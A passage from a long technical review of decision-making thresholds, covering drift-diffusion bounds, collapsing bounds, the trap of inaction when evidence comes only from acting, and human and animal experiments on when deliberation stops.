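where $c$ is the price of a unit of time, $\alpha$ is the noise in each signal and $\sigma_0$ is the spread of values the agent expected beforehand. With $c = 0.05$ and the other two at 1, the bound is $10/(1+t)$. The agent should stop at a lead of about 1 after 9 units of time and about 0.5 after 19. Its confidence that the leading option is better is then a little under 60% after 9 units and only 53% after 19. An agent that held out for 80% after 9 units would be paying to separate options that it expects to differ by about 0.1, which is the price of just two more units of time.

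For a given pair of options, slower choices are also less accurate than faster ones if the bound falls over time, more accurate if it rises, and equally accurate if it is constant. This applies within one kind of decision. People presumably expect flats to vary more in value than lunches, so they should deliberate longer over two flats than over two lunches that differ in value by the same amount.

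Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, reached the same conclusion by comparing the value of choosing now with the value of waiting a moment longer:

$$V = \max\big\{\max(\hat r_1, \hat r_2),\; E[V_{\text{next}}] - c\,\delta t\big\}$$

Here $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the rewards the agent currently expects from the two options, and $E[V_{\text{next}}]$ is the value it expects its position to have after a further moment $\delta t$. Adding 3 to both expected rewards adds 3 to the value of choosing and 3 to the value of waiting, so it does not change which is larger. The agent therefore only needs to track the difference between the expected rewards, as a drift-diffusion model does. The bounds on that difference narrow over time because new evidence changes the estimates a great deal at first and hardly at all later.

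If the agent faces a long series of choices in a limited time, every moment it spends on one choice delays the rest. It then effectively loses $c + \rho$ per unit of time it deliberates, where $\rho$ is the average reward it earns per unit of time. With $c = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.15$, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.20, which cuts the late bound to a quarter of its height. Bounds should therefore fall faster where rewards are generally high. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* found no such effect of overall reward, so people may not adjust their bounds this way even if they should.

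Tajima and colleagues' result also has limits as a theory of the best policy. If utility levels off as rewards grow, adding 3 to both rewards no longer adds the same utility to both options, so a bound on the difference alone is no longer best.

### Bounds that stay level or rise

Uncertainty about difficulty does not always make the best bound fall. In *Time-varying decision boundaries*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) imagine a financial adviser who watches an asset's price move up or down and must say whether the asset is rising or falling. The adviser wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time, and each recommendation brings a delay as long as 150 observations. As with the coin, the evidence is how many more moves have gone one way than the other.

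The table's first column shows how often an asset moves in its true direction. Where there are two kinds of asset, they are equally common, and the adviser can't tell in advance which kind it is watching. The leads come from Malhotra and colleagues, and the confidence levels follow from them by Bayes' rule. The early confidence assumes every move so far was in the same direction, and the later confidence applies after about 40 to 45 moves.

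| Kinds of asset | Best lead early on | Confidence | Best lead later | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% only | 5 | 99% | 5 | 99% |
| 70% or 50% | 4 | 81% | 0 (guess) | 50% |
| 70% or 60% | 5 | 95% | 5 | 90% |
| 95% or 60% | 4 | 97% | 6 | 92% |

A 50% asset gives no evidence, because its moves are random. If the adviser has seen 11 ups and 9 downs in the mixture of 70% and 50% assets, the chance that this asset is informative has dropped from 50% to 19%. It soon makes sense to guess and move on to another asset. In the mixture of 95% and 60% assets, a lead that grows slowly at first suggests a 60% asset. More observations are worthwhile for such an asset, so the adviser should wait for a larger lead before guessing.

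The best bound in a mixture starts between the bounds that suit each kind of asset alone. Over time, it either stays there or moves towards the bound that suits the harder kind. It falls if the harder kind is close to hopeless, and may rise if the harder kind only needs more observations. Confidence at the bound falls in all three mixtures, so a fixed confidence threshold would be wrong in all of them. A fixed lead would be right in the one mixture where the best lead never changes.

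The adviser's prior also matters more as time passes. Suppose 70% of assets are rising, and the mixture contains 70% and 50% assets. After a long enough wait, the adviser should recommend buying even if downs slightly outnumber ups, because the observations are probably uninformative and the prior still favors a rising asset.

Malhotra and colleagues also allowed the adviser to opt out of a recommendation. Opting out is worthwhile only if the assets vary in difficulty and the reward for opting out is set carefully. If all assets are equally hard, an adviser with a lead of zero after 30 observations is in the same position as when it began, so if it was right to start, it should not give up. If difficulty varies, the same lead suggests that the asset is a hard one. The best time to opt out therefore depends on what the agent has learned about the problem as well as on its confidence in an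 answer.

### When confidence leaves out part of the belief

Huang and Rao (2013), in *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain*, model the moving-dots task as choosing actions based on beliefs about both the direction and the strength of the motion. Their model does not need a falling bound as a separate assumption. A policy that maximizes future reward uses the whole belief state, of which confidence about direction is only one part.

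The difference is clearer when a decision depends on two things at once. Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli*, extend the drift-diffusion model to such cases. In one of their tasks, a person sees the letter A or B, and later the letter X or Y. One button is right for A followed by X or B followed by Y, and the other button is right for the remaining pairs. If $p$ is the probability that the first letter was A, $q$ is the probability that the second is X, and the two are independent, the probability that the first button is right is

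$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If $p$ is 0.5, this is 0.5 for any value of $q$, so a clear view of the second letter doesn't help someone who has no idea what the first letter was.

Suppose two people are both 82% confident in the first button. The first person is 90% sure of A and 90% sure of X, while the second is certain of A and 82% sure of X. A perfect look at the second letter would raise the first person's confidence in the button to only 90%, but would make the second person certain. A threshold on confidence in the button treats them alike, even though the second person has more to gain from another look.

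Shvartsman and colleagues computed the best policy for a version of this task in which the penalty is 1 for observing either letter alone, 1.5 for observing both and 40 for a wrong answer. The agent should observe both letters until it has enough evidence about one of them, and then observe only the other. The surer it is of one letter, the more evidence it should demand about the other, because identifying the second letter is then more useful. This leads to the odd prediction that making one letter harder to see should speed up decisions.

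In a related task, where people report the direction of an arrow and ignore the arrows around it, their model can reduce to the ordinary drift-diffusion model, in which fixed bounds are best. This happens when the surrounding arrows carry no information and don't interfere with perception.

A third option also complicates the best policy. An agent that is 60% confident in one option may assign the remaining 40% to a single rival or split it between two. Marshall and colleagues explain that the best boundaries for three options are curved and change over time, so a fixed confidence threshold cannot reproduce them.

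### When the largest prize carries the largest loss

A fixed threshold can also fail when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose option A gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 90 if it fails, and the agent is 85% confident that it will succeed. Option B gains 4 or loses 1, with a confidence of 70%. Their expected values are

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 90 = -5, \qquad 0.70 \times 4 - 0.30 \times 1 = 2.5.$$

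If motivation strength is the size of the prize, an agent following the two-condition rule always considers A first. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent accepts A, at an expected loss of 5. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent waits and misses B's expected gain of 2.5.

No other fixed threshold would make the agent take B, the good bet. Any threshold low enough for B to pass also lets A pass, and the agent wants A more, so it takes A. If the threshold is too high for A, the agent does nothing. Filtering the options before choosing doesn't change this, because A survives any filter that B survives.

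Giving each option its own threshold, derived from its gain and loss, solves part of the problem. The right thresholds are 0.90 for A and 0.20 for B, so A fails and B passes. But an agent that chooses an option before checking thresholds still waits, because it chooses A and never checks B. To act on B, it has to rule out the options that fail their thresholds and then choose among the rest.

A defender of the rule could reply that a sensible agent doesn't want A very much, given what it stands to lose. If motivation strength is expected value, the agent ranks B first. But a threshold of 0.8 still blocks B, because confidence in B is only 0.70. This counts the 30% chance of failure twice, since B's expected value already allows for it. An agent that compares expected values needs no separate confidence condition.

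Waiting can still be right, for example when a test would settle whether A will succeed. But an agent with a threshold of 0.9 waits whenever its confidence is below 0.9, even if it has nothing to learn by waiting.

### The trap of inaction

An agent watching dots or prices gets evidence while it waits. But if evidence comes only from acting, an agent that waits until it is confident may never act.

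*The Learning Trap*, an essay by Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, shows this in a simulation. A software engineer chose the line of argument, reproduced the results and entered the essay in a competition. The essay responds to Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that people understand the long-run effects of their actions too poorly for impartial altruism to favour any option over another.

At each of 500 steps, the simulated agents can try one of ten projects or take a safe option worth 0. The projects' true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half are harmful. The agents learn about a project only by trying it, which gives them a noisy reading of its value, with a standard deviation of 2.

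A cautious agent considers a range of prior beliefs, with average project values from −1.5 to 1.5. It tries a project only if the project looks better than the safe option under every prior. A second agent has the same beliefs but picks at random among the options those beliefs don't rule out. A third agent uses a single prior and ordinary Bayesian learning.

Over 300 runs, the Bayesian agent earned about 661 on average and the random picker about 670, a difference the essay attributes to chance. The cautious agent earned 0 because it never tried a project. Every project looks bad at first under the most pessimistic prior, and the agent can only get evidence that might change this by trying one. Five trials with an average reading of 1.5 would make a project look worthwhile even under that prior. The pattern was the same when the projects were harmful on average and the readings were noisier.

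An ordinary confidence threshold can cause the same problem. An agent with a single prior centred on 0 begins with 50% confidence that any given project is better than the safe option. If it requires 80% confidence to start a project, it never starts one, and so never gets the evidence that could raise its confidence. Someone watching moving dots does not have this problem, because the dots keep providing evidence whatever the person does.

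In a second model in the essay, the agent makes one choice and never observes the consequences. Acting on a best guess then does no better than tossing a coin, so refusing to act loses nothing on average.

A third model gives the agent a safe income of 1 per step and a chance to explore something unfamiliar. With probability $p$, exploring raises its income to 2 per step for all $T$ steps. Otherwise it does a one-time harm of 50 and uses up a step. Success therefore gains $T$ and failure loses 51, so by the cost-benefit formula the agent should explore if

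$$p \ge \frac{51}{T+51}.$$

An agent needs less confidence to take the same gamble when it has longer to use what it learns. With 10 steps left, it should explore only if it is at least 84% confident of success. With 100 steps left, the threshold is 34%, and with 500 it is 9%.

DiGiovanni replied that the original argument held only that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer one option to another, and so never recommended inaction. DiGiovanni added that nobody knows $T$, and that learning about some new considerations is different from learning about all those that determine whether an action does good or harm. These are serious objections to the essay's conclusions about altruism, where the most important effects may lie far in the future and one trial may reveal very little about them. They don't affect the narrower result that an agent will remain inactive if it can learn only by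 acting and acts only when it has already learned enough.

### What training leaves open

*Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer, 2018) develops models in which the learner sets a threshold at the start of each trial, then adjusts it after seeing how much it earned and how long it took. The learner always has a threshold, though it may be a bad one.

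Training a flexible policy offers no such guarantee, because training rewards the policy's results, not how it chooses its actions. A policy that faces the choice between A and B many times can learn to take B because B gains 2.5 on average and A loses 5. It doesn't have to represent the prize, the loss and the chance of success separately.

Malhotra and colleagues improve a policy without setting a confidence threshold. They start with a policy that chooses "go" in every situation, calculate what it earns, change the action wherever the alternative would earn more, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is a table that lists "wait" or "go" for each combination of lead and number of observations. The table does not include the probability of being right, although the calculation uses it.

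When all assets move in their true direction 70% of the time, the finished table's entry is "go" at a lead of 5. An adviser that calculated its confidence and stopped at 98% would also stop there, because a lead of 4 justifies 97% confidence and a lead of 5 justifies 99%. Both policies take the same action after every history, so training on these assets rewards them equally. They would differ only if someone told both that the assets now move in their true direction 60% of the time. The policy with a confidence threshold would then wait for a lead of 10, while the policy that follows the table would still stop at 5, where only 88% confidence is justified.

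Training on both kinds of asset, with labels, would distinguish a policy that always stops at a lead of 5 from one that adapts, because the fixed policy would earn less. This fits Cifuentes's proof that a policy capable of many goals must contain a model of its environment. But even the adaptive policy could store one lead for each label and never compute a confidence. When the best confidence threshold changes with time, as it does in the mixtures, a well-trained policy should not have a fixed one.

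### A threshold for every history

Someone who believes in the two-condition rule can still describe any of these policies with it. Take any policy that either acts or waits after each history $h$, and suppose its confidence is never quite 1. Define its threshold as

$$\theta(h) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the policy acts after } h\\ 1 & \text{if it waits.}\end{cases}$$

If motivation strength is also highest for whichever option the policy takes, the rule reproduces the policy. For example, an agent that acts only on Tuesdays has a threshold of 0 on Tuesdays and 1 on other days. If the policy acts with some probability, a threshold that varies at random can reproduce that too. Because the threshold can be chosen to fit whatever the agent has done, this description doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

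Fudenberg and colleagues show that any time-varying bound, however strange, is optimal for some penalty on waiting, provided that the agent can stop only at a limited set of moments. They work backwards from the end and set the penalty at each moment so that an agent at the bound is indifferent between stopping and waiting. An observer who is free to choose the penalty can therefore justify almost any behaviour.

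Fudenberg and colleagues note that a model much like drift-diffusion can fit any pattern of choices and response times if the evidence may move in any way. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* shows that, even with ordinary random evidence, changing only the shape of the bounds can produce very different patterns.

The rule becomes informative when a researcher uses a threshold estimated in one situation to predict behaviour in another. This requires a separate measure of confidence, because a change in behaviour could come from a change in confidence or in the threshold. Rewording a question without changing its meaning or payoffs may change how confident people are, but it should not change the level of confidence at which they act. If they act at 80% confidence with one wording and 65% with another, recording two thresholds only describes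 the difference without explaining it.

Depending on how a model defines confidence, adding an option that the agent would never choose can change how much evidence a fixed threshold requires. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, the agent acts when its preference for an action crosses a threshold, and all the preferences sum to one. If the evidence totals for two actions are 2 and 0, the preference for the first is 0.88. If a third action with a total of 0 becomes available, that preference drops to 0.79. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would act in the first case and wait in the second, although it has learned nothing new about the action it prefers.

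A good threshold should fall as a deadline approaches. If the threshold is fixed, people should show the same confidence in every decision they make before the deadline, early or late. If it falls, the account can still make predictions, provided that the researcher uses the penalty for being late to calculate in advance how the threshold will fall.

### How much a simple threshold loses

A fixed threshold can be the wrong rule in theory and still work well. Kilpatrick and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no systematic study had measured how much agents gain by varying their thresholds over time. *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* (Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues, 2019) provided such a study for a common kind of experiment.

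In a simulated task, an agent watches two flashing stimuli and decides which flashes more often. A right answer earns 1,000 points and a wrong one loses 500. Observations also use up points, 500 in total over 30 observations, and an agent that has not decided by that deadline loses 1,000. In one version, each observation uses more points than the last, and the best confidence threshold falls throughout. In the other, each observation uses fewer points than the last, and the best threshold rises before it collapses at the deadline.

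Boehm and colleagues compared the best varying threshold with the best fixed one at 201 combinations of flash rates. The fixed threshold earned at least 95% of the maximum in 85% of the settings when the penalty for each further observation rose, and in 95% of them when it fell. This is partly because slow evidence leads to late decisions, so the height of the threshold early on hardly matters. The fixed threshold did noticeably worse on hard problems with a rising penalty, but not on nearly impossible ones, where the best policy is to guess.

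These simulations varied the penalty for taking time but kept difficulty constant within each setting, so they don't show how much a fixed threshold loses when easy and hard problems are mixed. Malhotra and colleagues' mixture of 70% and 60% assets suggests that the loss is often small, since the best lead doesn't change in that mixture. Khodadadi and colleagues used a more extreme mixture, with a canoe on a screen moving towards the correct side either 75% or 51% of the time. The best single falling threshold earns only about 3% more than first judging whether the trial is easy and then applying a fixed threshold that suits it.

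Simple thresholds are also easier to find. A fixed threshold is one number, so an agent can raise or lower it and see whether it earns more. To calculate the best policy for the letter task, Shvartsman and colleagues had to determine an action for each of 12,100 combinations of belief. They consider a fixed threshold a sensible choice for an agent with limited computing power, but warn that it can do arbitrarily badly if the evidence is unfavourable enough. Even one number can be hard to learn, as several of Khodadadi and colleagues' participants failed to learn to decide quickly on hard, poorly paid trials, although a cue identified them.

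This defence works best when the options have similar stakes and evidence arrives whether or not the agent acts. In the choice between A and B, even the best fixed threshold earns 0 when 2.5 is available. In the simulation with ten projects, an agent with a single prior could escape the trap by lowering its threshold to 0.5, but this is difficult to learn because every threshold above 0.5 earns 0. An agent that starts at 0.80 and tries 0.75 and 0.85 cannot tell which way to move.

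## Behavioural experiments: when people stop deliberating

It is hard to observe whether people keep to a fixed threshold, because the evidence builds up inside their heads. In most experiments, researchers see only which option a person chose and how long the choice took. They then fit a model, such as the drift-diffusion model, by finding the drift rate, bound and non-decision time that best reproduce those choices and times. The experimenter sets which option is correct. In a moving-dots task, for example, it is the direction in which most of the dots are moving.

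### Inferring a bound

Suppose someone is right 88% of the time and takes 1.16 seconds on average. If 0.4 seconds of that is non-decision time and the noise is set to 1, the drift-diffusion formulas give a drift rate of 1 and a bound of 1. If the non-decision time is really 0.2 seconds, the same data give a drift rate of 0.89 and a bound of 1.12. Researchers can narrow the range of estimates by using the whole distribution of response times instead of the average, but they still infer the bound from a model that may be wrong.

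The method does detect changes in caution. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the fitted bound was 1.29 when people were told to be fast and 1.63 when they were told to be accurate. The fitted non-decision time also tended to be longer under the accuracy instructions (349 against 306 milliseconds), so in the model, greater caution explained only part of the delay.

Researchers cannot determine the absolute size of a bound by fitting the model, because doubling the noise, the drift rate and the bound together leaves every choice and response time unchanged. They therefore fix the noise at some value and measure the bound relative to it. If tiredness doubled someone's noise but did not change their drift rate or bound, the fitted drift rate and bound would both halve, and the person would wrongly look less cautious.

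Fitting also takes many trials, so the estimated bound is mostly an average, which can easily hide the fact that someone used a high bound on some decisions and a low one on others.

### Putting the evidence on the screen

Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, avoided these problems by making the accumulated evidence visible. In their online task, a pigeon starts midway between two piles of seeds and takes five steps a second. Each step is random, but the steps lean towards one pile on average. The participant can press a key at any time to predict which pile the pigeon will reach.

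The pigeon's distance from the middle is the accumulated evidence, so its position at the moment of commitment is the bound. The pigeon keeps moving during the short delay before the participant presses a key. Kalburge and colleagues estimated this delay by finding how many steps before the key press the pigeon's side best matched the participant's choices, which was usually one or two.

Three groups of 60 people each did a different version of the task. In the first, rewards and penalties changed. In the second, signal quality (how strongly the steps leaned to one side compared with their randomness) changed between blocks of trials or between single trials. In the third, it also changed partway through a trial.

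When conditions stayed the same, people's bounds were close to flat. In a block with a weak signal and a penalty for errors, the bound fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per step, excluding decisions of one or two steps. At that rate, it would fall by a fifth of a standard deviation, the person's usual scatter, over twenty steps. That scatter was no larger than in simulated participants with a fixed bound, so most of it probably came from the difficulty of measuring a bound when the pigeon moves in jumps.

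### Changing the rewards

Each block allowed 600 steps, and each trial used one step to start plus the number of steps the participant waited. The table compares two made-up strategies under the three payoff schemes the first group faced. One always guesses after a single step, and the other waits 19 steps and is right 90% of the time.

| For a right answer | For an error | Coins from guessing | Coins from waiting |
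|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | no penalty | 150 | 27 |
| 1 coin | lose 4 coins | −450 | 15 |
| 1 coin | lose 30 steps | 18 | 23 |

Guessing works very well when errors carry no penalty, but it does very badly if each error loses four coins. When an error uses up 30 steps instead, the two strategies earn similar amounts. Kalburge and colleagues simulated a full range of bounds and found the same pattern, so a participant who wanted coins should have raised their bound between the first and second schemes and had little reason to change it for the third.

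Most people did this. Between the first two schemes, the median participant raised their bound by about a tenth of the distance to the seeds. Bounds did not change systematically between the second and third. People also kept their own level of caution, and those with low bounds under one scheme tended to have low bounds under the next (correlations of 0.68 and 0.63).

### Changing the signal

If the pigeon's average step doubles while its randomness stays the same, a position that justified 80% confidence now justifies 94%. People aiming for a certain level of confidence should therefore need less distance when the signal is strong. Consistent with this, the second group used lower bounds in blocks with a strong signal than in blocks with a weak one.

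When trials with strong and weak signals came in random order, people used about the same bound for both, close to the one that suited strong signals. This kept them fast when the signal was strong but left them with less reason to be confident when it was weak.

In some of the third group's blocks, the signal became stronger or weaker partway through every trial, and a timer counted down to the change. After the signal strengthens, further steps are worth more, so the bound should usually rise. After it weakens, someone with a high bound should lower it, but someone with a very low bound should raise it a little, because a few more steps still help.

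People's bounds tended to shift in the direction that would earn them more, but the correlations were weak: 0.34 when the signal improved and 0.26 when it got worse. After the change, bounds were higher when the signal had improved than when it had got worse. A fixed confidence threshold would make bounds fall after an improvement, because each new step is then stronger evidence and the pigeon needn't be as far out to justify the same confidence. The third group's behaviour is some evidence, though noisy, against such a threshold.

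### Good enough

Kalburge and colleagues conclude that people were "satisficing", or settling for a bound that earned a good reward without searching for the best one. When people lost four coins for an error, earnings rose steeply as the bound moved away from zero, then levelled off before peaking about halfway to the seeds, so someone who stopped somewhat short of halfway earned only a little less than the maximum.

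The payment scheme may have encouraged this. The paper's methods section describes a bonus of $1 for every block in which a participant earned at least 80% of the coins that an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical participant who always uses the best bound, would have earned. Participants would therefore have gained no extra money by improving their bound once they had reached 80%. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes a bonus proportional to coins, which would have rewarded further improvement.

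Reviewers of Kalburge and colleagues' paper at the journal *eLife* wanted a closer comparison with an ideal observer, because the existing one was mainly qualitative. It shows that people's bounds were reasonably placed and usually moved in the right direction, but it doesn't give a single number for how far people fell short of the ideal. The reviewers also asked whether any individual's bound shifted within a trial by more than its ordinary variation.

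They also criticise the analysis for assuming that people stop the first time the pigeon reaches their bound. People might instead wait for a run of steps in one direction, or let the pigeon pass the bound and come back. Since the whole path is recorded, researchers could test these rules against each other, which they can rarely do when the evidence is hidden.

### Caution carried over from the last decision

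Bounds also shift from one decision to the next. Desender, Boldt and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, fitted an accumulation model to three perceptual tasks without feedback on accuracy. After people reported low confidence in a decision, the fitted bound was higher on the next one, whether or not the first decision had been correct.

*Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (2016) found the opposite effect in a task where the reward depended on getting two decisions in a row right. People gathered more evidence for the second decision when they were confident in the first. The model comparison clearly favoured a change in the stopping rule over the main alternative, that people had concentrated harder.

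Both adjustments make sense. If the reward for two right answers is 10 and someone is 90% sure of the first, getting the second right is worth 9 on average. If they are only 60% sure of the first, it is worth 6, so extra evidence about the second is less useful. When decisions are separate, low confidence doesn't make the next answer less valuable, but it suggests that the current bound may be too low for the task. Confidence can therefore help set the next threshold as well as being compared with the present one.

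### Evidence that ends in secret

The pigeon's position already gives participants a running total of the evidence, so the task can't show whether people accumulate evidence when they have to do it themselves. *Probing the role of sequential sampling and integration in decisions* (Hajimohammadi, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where they might not. Sixteen people saw two overlaid striped patterns and judged which had the higher contrast. The picture contained no random noise, and people could answer only after it disappeared.

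On every trial, the period for judging the patterns lasted 1.6 seconds. On most trials the difference in contrast was slight and lasted 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or the full 1.6 seconds, but the experimenters didn't tell participants that it could end early. On the other trials the difference was obvious and stayed throughout, which helped to convince participants that it always lasted the full period. They therefore had no reason to hurry on the trials where the evidence would end early.

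Accuracy rose with each increase in duration, including the last, from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. Someone who always decided within 0.8 seconds would not have benefited from that last increase, so on the difficult trials people generally hadn't all stopped sampling by then. They also answered slightly faster after seeing the evidence for longer, which suggests that some had still not committed when the picture vanished.

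Another possibility, raised by one reviewer, is that people who believed the difference would last to the end might have paid most attention to the final moments, when only the longest trials still contained evidence. This may explain part of the last improvement. It doesn't explain the rise between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds well, since anyone who attended only at the end would have been guessing in both cases.

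The results also don't establish that people used a bound. Models with and without a bound reproduced the accuracy about equally well, because a person who commits early to the right answer gets the same score as one who keeps looking. Hajimohammadi and colleagues needed recordings of brain activity to find signs of early commitment on the easy trials.

People sometimes stop using evidence that is still in front of them. In *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation* (Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian, 2020), observers saw a series of images and judged which of the possible sources they came from. Even when observers couldn't control how many images they saw, they set hidden bounds on their perceptual decisions, so later images had less influence on the choice. Prolonged sampling is therefore not a general habit. It may have been worthwhile in the contrast trials because most of them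 were difficult.

### Deciding on one striking observation

Accuracy can improve with time even if people never add observations together. In *extrema detection*, a person waits for a single observation strong enough to exceed a criterion and answers based on it alone. Suppose observations favour the right option by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the person responds to the first one beyond 2 in either direction. They will be right 72% of the time, after an average of 20 observations.

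If the person raises the criterion to 2.5, accuracy rises to 76% but the average wait grows to about 70 observations. If the evidence becomes twice as strong and the criterion stays at 2, accuracy rises to 87% and the average wait falls to 16. Under extrema detection, then, caution makes decisions slower and more accurate, and stronger evidence makes them faster and more accurate. Researchers usually take both patterns as signs of accumulation.

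This strategy is wasteful, because an agent that added up its observations could reach 72% accuracy with the original evidence after about 5 of them instead of 20. The strategy's advantage is that it requires no running total. But it breaks the link between commitment and confidence, because a person might answer "left" after one striking observation even though everything they saw before it favoured "right".

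Hajimohammadi and colleagues found that two versions of extrema detection explained their accuracy data as well as accumulation did. When no observation passed the criterion, people guessed in one version and went with the most extreme observation so far in the other. A third strategy, basing the answer on one observation from a random moment, did much worse. A reviewer found this puzzling because the same strategy had performed well in earlier work. Even with the brain recordings, Hajimohammadi and colleagues could not rule out the guessing version of extrema detection.

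Other data favour accumulation more clearly. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* compared accumulation with extrema detection and single snapshots on several datasets from humans, monkeys and rats, and accumulation consistently explained the data better. Accumulation is therefore the better default assumption for such tasks, but these results don't establish what people do when the picture is still and the answer is delayed.

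In the pigeon task, many participants sometimes responded after only a step or two, with the pigeon still close to the middle. This is the clearest behavioural sign of deciding without accumulating evidence. Kalburge and colleagues interpret these responses as fast guesses. Anyone fitting a model with a bound on every trial would have to explain them another way, for instance with a starting point that varies, and could misjudge the person's caution.

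### When people stop judging their confidence

People often keep gathering evidence after a choice, which changes their confidence. *Modelling Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in the Stopping Rule for Confidence Judgments* (Herregods, Le Denmat and Desender, 2023) proposes that this second period ends at another pair of bounds, one for growing more confident and one for growing less so.

Suppose the drift rate and noise are both 1, and a person chooses when one option leads by 1. To judge their confidence, they then wait until the lead grows to 2 or disappears, which takes 0.76 seconds on average. The lead grows to 2 88% of the time if the choice was right and 12% of the time if it was wrong. If they narrow the confidence bounds to 1.5 and 0.5, the average wait falls to 0.23 seconds, but their confidence becomes a worse guide to whether they were right, because the figures are now 73% and 27%.

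To test the idea, Herregods and colleagues asked people to make either fast or accurate decisions, and separately to give either fast or carefully considered confidence ratings. The decision instruction moved the fitted decision bounds, and the rating instruction moved the fitted confidence bounds. In the published version, Herregods, Le Denmat and Desender (2025) compared five models across two experiments. The best model had confidence bounds that slowly converged.

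This is good evidence that people can control how carefully they judge their own confidence. However, this kind of confidence bound determines when someone finishes assessing a choice they have already made, whereas the confidence threshold in the two-condition rule determines whether they are sure enough to make the choice. A hurried person could therefore lower one without changing the other.

### One accumulation process or two

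If the process that produces a choice continues until the person rates their confidence, the rating should depend on how much evidence they had when they chose. A separate process for the rating could start afresh. *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports* tested these two accounts with 14 people, who each completed 2,160 trials. They judged the direction of moving dots within 1.5 seconds, then chose a rating from "certain left" to "certain right" while the dots kept moving. The deadline for the rating was 0.7 seconds in some blocks and 3 seconds in others.

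People used surprisingly little of the available time, giving their ratings after 0.23 seconds on average with the short deadline and 0.38 seconds with the long one. Under the short deadline, they changed their minds less often and their confidence predicted less well whether they had been right, although it was no lower on average. This fits with narrower confidence bounds.

Models in which people rated their confidence on reaching a bound outperformed models with an internal time limit by an average of 28.5 points on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It was not possible to tell from the behavioural data whether there was one process or two. Allowing for a separate process improved the score by 3 points, and only the comparison with brain activity favoured a single process.

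Of the study's two reviewers, one considered the evidence for a single process solid. The second accepted that information from before the choice carries over into confidence but doubted that this requires a single continuous process. A separate process could combine the evidence at the moment of choice with other cues, such as how long the decision took or how clear the dots looked. The study tested only a few versions of this alternative. In the single-process model, evidence also had to build up more than twice as fast after the choice as before it (1.69 against 0.75). The second reviewer suggested that people might instead have been quickly reading off a judgement they had largely formed already.

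In an experiment by Balsdon and colleagues, observers set hidden bounds on the evidence they used for their choices but not for their confidence, so images that came too late to affect a choice could still affect how sure they felt. A single process can account for this if it keeps running after commitment, but it then needs different stopping rules for choice and confidence.

*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025) also supports the view that people keep accumulating evidence after they choose. In 13 of 15 patients, a model that included evidence after the choice fitted better than one that stopped at the choice. Some of that advantage may arise simply because the first model has an extra adjustable parameter, the time at which the person reads off their confidence. Stronger evidence is that confidence better distinguished right answers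 from wrong ones in patients for whom the model estimated a later time.

### Do bounds fall during a decision?

People are usually less confident in their slower decisions. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* attributes this to a time discount that is not perfectly calibrated to the task. A falling bound would have much the same effect, because people would then make late decisions on less evidence.

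An agent with a fixed bound of 1 that faces the earlier mixture of easy and hard decisions, with drift rates of 2 and 0.5, may have good reason to be 90% confident after a quarter of a second and 75% confident after two seconds. An agent that knows its drift rate is 1 would have the same two levels of confidence if its bound fell from 1.10 to 0.55 over that time. Researchers cannot tell the two agents apart from confidence ratings alone, or from the accuracy of early and late decisions if the agents' confidence is justified. They need the full pattern of response times, a measure of the evidence, or both.

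This helps explain why the dispute over falling bounds has lasted. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* cites several studies that found falling bounds, several that found the opposite, and one with mixed results. *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds* (2018) compared models with fixed and falling bounds on data from a tightly controlled experiment and concluded, as its title indicates, that bounds fall under some conditions.

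Time pressure may be one of those conditions. In *A single evidence accumulation process informs perceptual choices and subsequent confidence reports*, people had only 1.5 seconds to choose, and the model of their initial choices had a substantially falling bound. Hajimohammadi and colleagues also got better fits with a falling bound once they included brain activity. Their participants could not answer until the picture disappeared and then had only half a second to respond, so it helped to have decided by then.

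The best evidence against declining bounds comes from the pigeon task, where Kalburge and colleagues measured bounds directly and found them almost flat. In most blocks, a flat bound is also the best policy in theory, because the signal quality stayed constant and individual trials had no deadline. People who kept a fixed bound in this task might still lower it when doing so would help them.

The blocks that mixed strong and weak signals are a better test, since a falling bound can be the best policy when difficulty is uncertain. Kalburge and colleagues report that people did not tend to use falling bounds there either. The paper's reviewers were not convinced, because the analysis seemed to compare only the difference between bounds on strong and weak trials, which would stay at zero if both bounds fell by the same amount. Even if the bounds were flat, people may have had little to gain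 by lowering them, since a wide range of bounds gave nearly the same reward.

A version of the pigeon task with a deadline on every trial would separate these explanations. The best bound would fall as the deadline approached, and researchers could see from the pigeon's position whether people's bounds fell too, instead of inferring them from response times.

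## Brain recordings: what happens when an animal commits

In the pigeon task, participants could see the accumulated evidence on the screen. In monkeys, some neurons seem to track a running total of the evidence while the animal deliberates, so researchers can look for it in brain recordings.

### Rising to the same level

In most of this work, a monkey watches moving dots, some of which drift left or right together while the rest move at random. The monkey reports the direction of the shared motion by looking at one of two targets, and gets juice if it is correct. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) let two monkeys answer whenever they were ready. When 51.2% of the dots moved together, the monkeys made no errors and took less than half a second on average. With the weakest motion, they took more than a second and did little better than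 chance.

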